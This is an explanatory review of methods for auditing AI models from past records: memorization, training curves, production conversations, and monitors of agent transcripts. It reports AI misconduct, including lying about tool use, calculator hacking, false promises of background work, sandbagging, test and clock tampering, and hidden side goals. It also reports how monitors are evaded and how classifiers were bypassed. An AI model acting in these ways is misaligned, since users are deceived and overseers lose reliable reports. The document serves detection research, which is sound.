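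The 200 books don't support an estimate for all of Books3, because the researchers chose half of them deliberately, including many popular titles. But the other half were chosen at random, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of one of them, *The Alchemist*. The results also depend on prompt length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the extractable share rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts, so a low figure with a short prompt is weak evidence that a model has not memorized a book.

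This went unnoticed because the average combined a few heavily memorized books with many that were hardly memorized, and because nobody had a way to measure memorization of a single book. The evidence was already in weights that people had downloaded many thousands of times.

### Contamination in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI found memorization in its own coding results by looking at successes that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 such tasks, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In one task, which involved the Django software library, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that a parameter with this name might have been added around Django 4.1, and that the hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

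A human expert on Django might have known this too, so the transcript doesn't prove that the model had memorized the benchmark. But the model did use information from its training that the task was not supposed to require. Cutting off the internet would not have prevented this, unlike in the cases where an agent looks up the fix during a test.

OpenAI then searched for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 the description, fix and tests for each task, and had it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5's prompts could easily have given away the answer, so a second AI judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word.

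OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks these examples represent or how many points memorization added to any model's score. It recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where its search found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix. A later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken for reasons other than contamination.

If a lab knows that a task description leaves out something the tests require, it can search its old results for runs that passed anyway. The 31 tasks suggest this search, which would complement Kirgis and colleagues' list of tasks that almost no agent solved.

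### A bump in the loss curve

Splitting up training metrics can also make them more informative. The most familiar metric is the loss curve, which plots a model's average prediction error during training. The curve falls smoothly for most of training, but in many language models it has a small bump early on, where it briefly falls more steeply.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues investigated this bump at Anthropic in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), using dozens of snapshots saved while training 34 models. They examined the loss on individual tokens as well as the average loss. Comparing snapshots from before and after the bump showed that the models had become much better at predicting text that repeated something earlier in the same passage.

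In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, "Dursleys" occurs several times, and after the bump the models were much better at completing the word from its first few letters. They also became worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" until then. An average would combine this new mistake with the improvement, but looking at both suggests that the models had learned to find the last occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it.

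Olsson and colleagues attribute this to induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets a model use earlier tokens to predict the next one. An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the one before it. If a passage contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the induction head finds the token marked with A, which is B, and makes B more likely as the next token. It can do this for any A and B, including sequences that never occurred in training.

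The researchers measured how well a model uses earlier text by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. The difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then leveled off. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models can't combine heads across layers to form induction heads, and they showed neither the bump in the loss curve nor the improvement.

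Two changes that happen together could share a cause, so the researchers also altered the design of some models to make induction heads easier to form. One-layer models then showed the improvement, and larger models showed it earlier. Removing induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced the ability. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and some of them had only 15 snapshots, so changes could more easily appear to happen at the same time.

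The bump was visible because so many predictions changed at once. Olsson and colleagues point out that the effect of learning arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve. If one token in 10,000 depended on arithmetic and the loss on those tokens suddenly fell by 2, the average loss would fall by 0.0002. A change in safety-relevant behaviour could easily be as small.

### Sudden changes inside a smooth average

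Many sudden changes can add up to a smooth curve. If a model learns 100 skills, each abruptly and at a different time, and each skill contributes equally to the loss, the average loss falls in 100 small steps, which look like a gentle slope on a graph.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) divide the loss in two ways to find such steps. They first calculate a separate loss curve for each predicted token and group the tokens whose curves change at the same time, since those tokens may depend on the same skill. But a single prediction can require several skills. To add 347 and 285, for example, a model must add the digits in each column and carry a 1, so the loss on one digit of the answer combines its progress on both skills.

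Their second division deals with this by splitting each change in loss according to the direction in which the model's weights moved. A hiker's change in height works in a similar way, because it is roughly the slope to the north times the distance walked north, plus the slope to the east times the distance walked east. For a model, the corresponding calculation for one example is:

change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance the weights moved in it)

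Kangaslahti and colleagues look for the directions in which the loss has the sharpest curvature at successive checkpoints, and discard those along which the average loss rose over training. They add a correction for curvature because the slope alone is inaccurate where the loss surface is curved. This gives each token a separate curve for each direction, and they then group the tokens again.

They tried this on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but did not isolate carrying. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% when the loss was split by direction. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups that corresponded to grammatical constructions.

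The researchers report that 35.5% of the groups in the arithmetic model had a hidden breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none for ordinary loss curves. They define the start of a breakthrough as the point where a curve's change accelerates most, which even a nearly flat curve has. The percentage is therefore evidence about when the changes came, but little evidence of how sudden they were. The plotted curves are better evidence of suddenness, and some do change sharply.

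This would be hard to apply to an old training run at a commercial lab, because the researchers measured the small arithmetic model every 20 steps and few labs are likely to have kept checkpoints that close together. They also give no example of the method finding a harmful behaviour. The first division is much easier to apply, since a lab with even a few checkpoints can calculate the loss on separate groups of examples and see whether any group behaves differently.

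### Predicting memorization from early checkpoints

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a lab could use early checkpoints to predict that a model will memorize text the lab wants to keep out of its memory. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the checkpoints, the training data and the order in which it was used.

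The team gave each checkpoint the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the greedy continuation matched the next 32 exactly. They then used what each early checkpoint had memorized to predict what the finished model would memorize. The table shows results for the largest model, Pythia-12B, which was trained on about 146 million sequences.

| Sequences seen by the checkpoint | Precision | Recall |
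| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 million | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 65 million | 91.3% | 64.1% |
| 105 million | 91.6% | 80.9% |
| 126 million | 94.3% | 91.6% |

If the first of these checkpoints had memorized a sequence, the finished model almost always had too, but the checkpoint had memorized only half of the sequences that the finished model would. An engineer who checked it for customers' addresses and found none would have little assurance that the finished model hadn't memorized any. Smaller models were no better as predictors. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, had a precision of 95.6% but a recall of 19.7%. An engineer making this kind of check would depend on recall, which an earlier draft had substantially overstated for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code.

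Part of the difficulty comes from the yes-or-no measure, which counts a sequence as not memorized even if the model gets 31 of 32 tokens right. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the Pythia checkpoints with continuous measures in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average loss on sequences that the finished model had memorized separated from the loss on comparable sequences in under 1% of training. By step 10,000, about 7% of the way through, the loss alone predicted with 84.4% accuracy whether a sequence would end up memorized. Adding measures of how training updates affected each sequence raised the accuracy to 90.6%.

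Those accuracies come from a sample of 128 sequences, half of them memorized. A far smaller share of real training data is memorized. If 1% of sequences were going to be memorized, and the predictor were right 90.6% of the time both for those sequences and for the rest, only about 9% of its warnings would be correct. Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the extra measures for a whole dataset is infeasible. The method could still help an engineer check a short list of sensitive documents.

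They also could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences that Biderman and colleagues had listed as memorized. Tiny numerical differences between computers probably caused this. Such differences can reverse a close choice between two tokens, which changes whether a sequence counts as memorized, but they would hardly have changed Cooper and colleagues' probabilities.

Sorting the same models' answers by subject revealed a change much later in training. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models, reports that after 45% of training, those with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose terms were common in the training data. Most of the smaller models did not show this pattern.

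### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

A new measure can also make an apparent pattern disappear. In 2022, researchers reported that language models had "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. This worried people concerned with safety, because a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly, with no sign of it in smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Many benchmarks count an answer as right only if every part of it is right. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit sum and gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others.

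| Accuracy per digit | Chance that all five digits are right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

The model improves by 20 points at each step, but the score for whole answers rises by 14 points and then by 42. The jump would look sharper for a longer answer. The same multiplication makes a model very unlikely to reproduce a 50-token passage it hasn't memorized.

The argument applies to fixed outputs, so anyone who has kept the answers can test it by scoring them again. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct sums, the apparent jump disappeared. Larger models got steadily more digits right, as Quanta Magazine describes.

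Other researchers have found jumps that remain after rescoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. It scored them by accuracy, by the probability of the correct answer, and by the Brier score, the squared error of a model's predicted probabilities. All three measures began to improve at about the same point, once the model's training loss had fallen below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that separate training runs can fall into two groups, so a gradual curve across all runs may hide sudden changes in single runs.

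*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. This seems right, and induction heads are a good example of an abrupt change in a continuous measure. Rescoring takes little enough effort that a reviewer who finds a jump in old scores should do it before looking for a cause in the training data.

A jump that disappears under a smoother score may still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a cyberattack that fails at the fourth of five steps does no damage, so the all-or-nothing score can be closer to what people care about. The smoother score is more useful for warning, because it would show a model completing three steps, then four, while its success rate was still close to zero.

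## Searching production conversations for failures nobody has named

Conversations with users have no answer key, so reviewers can't rescore them as they can an old test. Reviewers also can't write a search for a failure that nobody has described. Anthropic and OpenAI have built tools for this situation that analyze the conversations and then generate hypotheses from them.

### Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an early tool of this kind, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Anthropic compares it to Google Trends. Claude summarizes conversations, groups them into clusters and then analyzes the clusters. Willison (2024) explains in a blog post about the research, also titled *Clio*, that the aim is to remove private details well before the end of this process.

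Anthropic used Clio partly to look for unknown problems around launches and major world events. According to *What LLM Users Want*, Clio revealed that many users were getting past Anthropic's safety classifier to use Claude for sexually explicit role-playing, and it found clusters of conversations that the classifier had wrongly flagged or wrongly passed. Finding the wrongly passed conversations is especially useful because they are otherwise hard to detect.

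Clusters like these mostly describe what users were doing. They are less useful for finding the model's mistakes, because a summary such as "the user wants help with a spreadsheet" could put a good answer and a disastrous one in the same cluster. OpenAI's later methods focus on the model's replies.

### Conversations in which the user became unhappy

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search OpenAI ran on past ChatGPT conversations. Without being told which failures to expect, AI judges look for conversations in which the user's sentiment got worse. They then assess whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused the change, and quote the evidence. Models cluster these diagnoses to identify common themes.

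In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but didn't make clear whether to delete entire rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows, without checking first or making a backup, and the user then reported that it had deleted all their data. A judge who saw only the macro might well have passed it, because the evidence of the failure was in the user's next message.

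In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not work that way. The user waited for hours before it admitted this. A third user received eight messages in a row that would each have looked fine alone, but they all ended with the same offer to continue when ChatGPT could have taken the obvious next step.

At least one of the failures the judges found was already known, though they had not been told to look for it. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 shortly before Sheahan's post, lists false claims of background work among the kinds of deception the company monitored in production traffic.

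Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. This makes sentiment a real signal but a weak filter. Suppose sentiment worsens in 10% of conversations, and violations are twice as common there as in the rest. Those conversations would contain only about 18% of all violations, so a search limited to them would miss the other 82%. The doubling may also be partly an artefact, since a judge that has just read an angry complaint may be readier to find fault with the reply before it. (OpenAI has another way to choose what to read, called LASER. According to OpenAI's *Research and Releases*, it combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to pick out data worth evaluating.)

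The most serious gap in searching for falling sentiment is that it can miss harm that users enjoy. People who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update seemed to like it, so this kind of search could easily have missed the problem. It would also miss an invented citation if the user said thank you and left. Sheahan reports that judges found some failures the users apparently hadn't noticed, but these were in conversations where sentiment had fallen anyway.

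The judges find harm to people other than the user only by luck. One user asked ChatGPT to rewrite messages begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, and ChatGPT eventually complied. The judges found this conversation because the messages expressed distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. They might have missed a scammer who wrote cheerful messages.

To check the method, OpenAI compared the judges' findings for three models with what people already knew about them. The judges found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o and was less colloquial, which matched public complaints that it was less warm. They rated GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5 at following instructions and honesty, in line with internal evaluations. This is good evidence that the judges can detect large differences between models, but it doesn't show that they would detect a rare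 failure.

### Better judges and old records

OpenAI also tested the judges on a set of conversations from production and from human testers, with problem behaviour over-represented. GPT-5 scored higher than o3, and o3 higher than o1, on a measure that combines precision and recall. GPT-5's severity ratings were also closer to human experts' ratings. Sheahan concludes that o1, which was only about a year old, had not been capable enough for this kind of audit.

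Searching an archive again with a better model can reveal more problems, even if nobody has added anything to it. If a lab used o1 to search its conversations and found little, that result would depend on o1's ability to find problems as well as on what the conversations contained, so the lab would have good reason to search them again with GPT-5. Astronomers likewise found new signals in the Parkes recordings as their search methods improved.

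However, when a lab changes the judge, it can't directly compare the new counts with earlier ones. If o1 found 50 cases of a failure in last year's conversations and GPT-5 finds 100 in this year's, the failure may not have become more common. The lab has to run GPT-5 on both years' conversations to find out.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A search for unhappy users finds a failure only after it has reached a user. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses stored conversations to look for failures before OpenAI releases a model.

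Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. It picks users' messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these simulated replies for new kinds of failure, and researchers add any important ones to the list they already track. For each failure on the list, they write instructions for an AI judge and then freeze them. The share of simulated replies that the judge flags is the forecast of how often that failure will occur after release. The researchers later run the same judges on real GPT-5.4 conversations to check the forecasts.

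The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

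These conversations are not a sample of everything people do with OpenAI's models. They come only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded:

- Temporary Chats
- conversations by OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise
- the API, through which other companies build the models into their own software
- Codex
- conversations with file attachments, which their system couldn't process

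A failure that mainly occurs when ChatGPT reads an uploaded contract could therefore be common in practice and absent from the forecasts.

An advantage of real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and at least 98.9% of ordinary evaluations.

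The simulation produces only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted. The Excel macro and each of the eight repeated offers might have passed this audit. The researchers report that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments, but those estimates concerned failures that a judge could recognize in a single reply.

### Which forecasts held up

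Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 in advance. The first was that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The second was that it would be more accurate than Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The table gives the p-value for each hypothesis, which is the chance of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed one if the simulation had no advantage.

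| Hypothesis | Forecasts of March 6 | Revised forecasts of April 20 | After corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better than assuming no change | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Better than Challenging Prompts | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.047 |

The revised forecasts came from a more realistic version of the simulation, which the team finished after GPT-5.4's release. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until April 21, so they made these forecasts without knowing the outcome. The team then corrected two errors it found after seeing the results, so Williams and colleagues don't count the final 0.047 as confirmation. Only the March forecasts existed when OpenAI released the model, and they support neither hypothesis.

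The first hypothesis failed at every stage. In the final analysis, one category, fabricated facts, was enough to make the simulation do worse on average, because the scoring rule gives more weight to errors about common failures.

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found none. But the test relied on the assumption that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and the only evidence of the audit's sensitivity is one earlier case, calculator hacking.

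The simulation was still often informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over three releases. If a failure really occurred 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. In the 13 cases where the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, a part of the test that no model had ever failed, so its results there couldn't show a change.

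The comparison with a no-change assumption is harder to interpret. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Assuming no change is bound to do badly in categories with large changes, and nobody can tell before a release which categories those will be.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

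| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the most impressive, because the rate more than tripled and the forecast was only 4% too low. However, these are the April forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published with the model, used an earlier run and concluded that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in disallowed or misaligned behaviour. Lying about tools and calculator hacking then both more than tripled. They remained rare, at about 0.2% and 0.04% of replies, so OpenAI may have had larger increases in mind.

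### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, so a user could think an answer was based on research when the tool had only done arithmetic. Williams and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, so training had presumably rewarded the model for appearing to search, whether or not it found anything. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the model also did this because a calculation returns no sources to cite.

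Calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in any of these models. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.2 system card that GPT-5.1 was deceptive in 7.7% of production traffic and GPT-5.2 in 1.6%. The card doesn't mention calculator hacking by name, but it counts reward hacking as deception, so calculator hacking may explain much of the difference.

Such a common failure could go unseen because nobody had thought to look for it and no existing category covered it. Users had little reason to complain, because an answer could be correct even if the search was fake. Filtering for conversations with worsening sentiment would therefore probably have found few of these cases.

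Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations with GPT-5, and they report that their audit "would have surfaced" calculator hacking before the release. OpenAI makes the same claim in its announcement, but also writes that the simulation "was able to surface calculator hacking before release". The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* includes both versions. Only "would have surfaced" is accurate, because OpenAI ran the simulation after it had released GPT-5.1.

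The retrospective test showed that conversations from before GPT-5.1 were enough to trigger the new behaviour, even if the older model's replies did not contain it. If OpenAI had run the simulation in time, the results would have contained examples of the behaviour.

It is less certain that anyone would have found them. An audit produces a list of possible problems, and somebody has to decide which ones matter. Someone who already knows about calculator hacking will recognize it immediately, but others might take it for odd but harmless tool use. Researchers can also keep adjusting an audit, without meaning to cheat, until it catches the case they know about. Williams and colleagues don't report how many other candidates their audit raised, which would help show how easy this one was to overlook. They describe the result as limited evidence, based on one fairly common behaviour.

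Even a clear finding might not have stopped the release, as the April 2025 launch of the GPT-4o update showed. A lab could get better evidence by saving the audit's complete list before every release and later checking whether it included the next new failure. That test wasn't possible with GPT-5.4 because the later audit found no new kind of failure.

### Why the forecast was 21 times too low

The simulation badly underestimated calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. It predicted that the behaviour would almost disappear, falling to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate tripled to 35.2. This was the simulation's largest error for that model. A team that relied on the forecast would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

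To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on openings from its own real conversations. This let them divide the error into two parts:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on old openings / rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings / actual rate)

The first part comes from changes in what users ask. The second comes from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, since the model and the kind of conversation are now the same. Without the second part, every forecast would have been correct to within a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, these differences must therefore account for at least a factor of eight (21 / 2.5).

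Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the system they used to generate replies, which differed from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since replaced it. So the stored conversations were adequate for this forecast, but the system that generated the replies was not.

The setting is harder to reproduce for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on the state of files and services at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the simulation is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original transcript, the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

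They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They ran this test on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees, all from the part of the traffic for which they had the full state of the code. A lab that keeps its transcripts but not the matching code could not repeat the test.

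### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers without access to OpenAI's conversations can use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer OpenAI models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic.

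Forecasts made with WildChat were weaker but usable. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made with recent OpenAI conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but that difference could be due to chance.

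Conversations from WildChat triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its rate in production. An outsider who had a description of the behaviour could therefore have measured it with public data, but this doesn't show that an outsider would have discovered it.

Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents as in the others. WildChat has little that resembles an agent's work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

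Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four labs and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. A model's behaviour in everyday conversations may therefore give some indication of how it behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another possible explanation, which is that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary failures such as poor handling of uncertainty. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

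## Tests of tools that propose their own hypotheses

OpenAI's main evidence that its audit can discover new failures was calculator hacking, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the test. A stricter test is to run a search tool on a collection of records in which people have labelled or planted a behaviour, and count how much of it the tool finds. Several groups have run tests like this, but the tests cover three different tasks.

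| Task | What the reviewer gives the tool |
| --- | --- |
| Find a described behaviour | A description, such as "the agent edits the tests so that they pass" |
| Find violations of a general rule | A rule, such as "the agent must solve the problem as intended" |
| Propose a behaviour nobody described | Transcripts, sometimes with an outcome to predict or a second group for comparison |

Success at finding described behaviours doesn't show that a tool can also discover new ones, though people often treat it as evidence. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using the git loophole on SWE-bench, and the model judged the search of the project's history to be "a routine investigation step". It recognized the problem only after they gave it the report describing the loophole.

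### MALT and described behaviours

The judges in CAISI's scanner looked for behaviours described in advance, using a list of known cheating risks for each benchmark. METR built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, to measure how well monitors of this kind perform.

| Transcripts | Number | Source of the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural runs with a labelled behaviour | 171 | Searches of existing runs, then human review |
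| Prompted runs | 1,505 | METR instructed the model to misbehave |
| Benign runs, reviewed | 1,014 | People read them |
| Benign runs, presumed | 8,229 | Nobody reviewed them, and METR expects about 6% of the labels to be wrong |

The natural runs include 103 with reward hacking. METR found these by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "hack" and "fast path", and using automated classifiers. Most of the prompted runs concern sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote that it was following instructions to sabotage a task, so METR had another model edit its reasoning, for example by changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

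The monitors were language models that read each transcript in pieces and scored it from 0 to 10. METR estimates that its staff can handle false alarms on about 5% of benign runs during an evaluation. At that false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Hiding the agent's chain of thought made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code.

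Even with these results, reviewers of an ordinary archive would have to read many false positives. If 1% of 10,000 transcripts contained reward hacking, the monitor would flag 87 of those 100 transcripts and 495 benign ones, for a precision of 15%.

In one surprising miss, o4-mini gave a score of 0 to a transcript in which the agent changed the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the true running time. In an evaluation of GPT-5, METR's monitors also missed a few obvious cases that staff found by other methods.

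METR warns against relying too much on these figures. MALT has few natural examples, none of which show severe sandbagging, and its prompted examples are often obvious. An agent that imitated a weaker model well might leave nothing suspicious in any single transcript.

### Docent

Docent, a transcript analysis tool from the research lab Transluce, can search for a behaviour that the user describes or answer an open question such as why an agent fails. In an early demonstration, it identified software packages that were missing from InterCode, a benchmark of coding and hacking tasks. Adding them raised GPT-4o's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%. The increase is good evidence that Docent found a real fault, though it doesn't show how many faults it missed.

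The best controlled test of Docent comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the project that used it to search for benchmark errors. People checked 49 runs that Docent had flagged for failing to follow instructions and agreed with 87% of the flags. They also checked 31 flags on another benchmark about whether the agent had verified its work, and agreed with all of them. The researchers did not estimate recall, and both checks covered behaviours that had been described to Docent.

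Transluce has since changed the tool. Its documentation now recommends an agent that writes an analysis plan for the user to edit, and no longer recommends refining a written rubric as the main method. The agent queries data about scores and models, reads individual transcripts, and writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Users can easily check those citations, but the 2025 precision figures don't measure how well the new agent discovers behaviours.

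### Meerkat and general rules

A judge that reads one transcript at a time can't find a violation that exists only across several. Suppose someone asks a model for a script that encrypts all the files on a computer, and in a separate conversation asks for a web page demanding payment to unlock them. The judge might pass each conversation, but the script and the web page together make ransomware.

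Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, describe Meerkat, a 2026 tool for finding such combinations. The reviewer writes a rule in ordinary language, and the search then has four steps:

1. Meerkat converts each transcript into an embedding and groups similar transcripts, with smaller groups inside larger ones.
2. An AI agent receives the rule, the transcripts and the groups. It can also use scores from a judge that has read each transcript separately.
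3. The agent scans the groups, reads examples from the suspicious ones and compares them with ordinary transcripts. It looks for a set of transcripts that together break the rule.
4. It gives a verdict on the whole collection and scores each transcript for how likely it is to be part of a violation.

The researchers tested Meerkat on collections with known violations. In the misuse tests, a model had split one harmful task into six innocent-looking requests, which the researchers mixed with benign ones. They made other collections from coding tasks in which agents had cheated (the ImpossibleBench and TRACE datasets) and from computer tasks in which an agent secretly pursued a second goal. Half of these other collections contained no violation.

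The table gives average precision, which measures how well a method ranks violating transcripts above benign ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of transcripts that are violating, which is about 0.01 if six of 600 are. All results are for the model Qwen3.5.

| Collection | Violating transcripts | Meerkat | Agent without groups | Judge reading one transcript at a time |
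| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber misuse | 6 in 120 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Cyber misuse | 6 in 600 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Biological misuse | 6 in 120 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Biological misuse | 6 in 600 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1 to 5 in 100 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| TRACE | 1 to 5 in 100 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Comparing transcripts clearly helps to find misuse split across several of them. The benefit of grouping them is less certain. In the larger cyber collections, the agent without groups did much better than Meerkat, but with GPT-5.4-mini the results reversed (0.30 for Meerkat and 0.14 without groups). The paper's claim that Meerkat outperforms monitors and simpler agents in all settings is too strong. At every collection size, at least one simpler method had a higher average precision than Meerkat in deciding whether an ImpossibleBench collection contained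 any cheating. On a second measure, Meerkat with Qwen3.5 was ahead for the smaller collections.

A single run can also be misleading. Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat with GPT-5.4 on one collection of 600 transcripts, ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. It ranked the violating transcripts better than chance in one of ten runs at the lowest level and five of ten at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. An attacker can make detection harder by adding text designed to scatter related requests across different groups, which lowered Meerkat's average precision from 0.10 to 0.01 in the researchers' test.

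These tests mostly measure how well tools find violations of a general rule, but some of the rules were quite specific. The rule for ImpossibleBench mentioned deleting tests and writing special code to satisfy them, which comes close to describing the behaviour the tool was meant to find. Rules can also come from the agent's own instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompts and checks whether its transcripts comply.

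### Leaked answers and model shortcuts in public benchmarks

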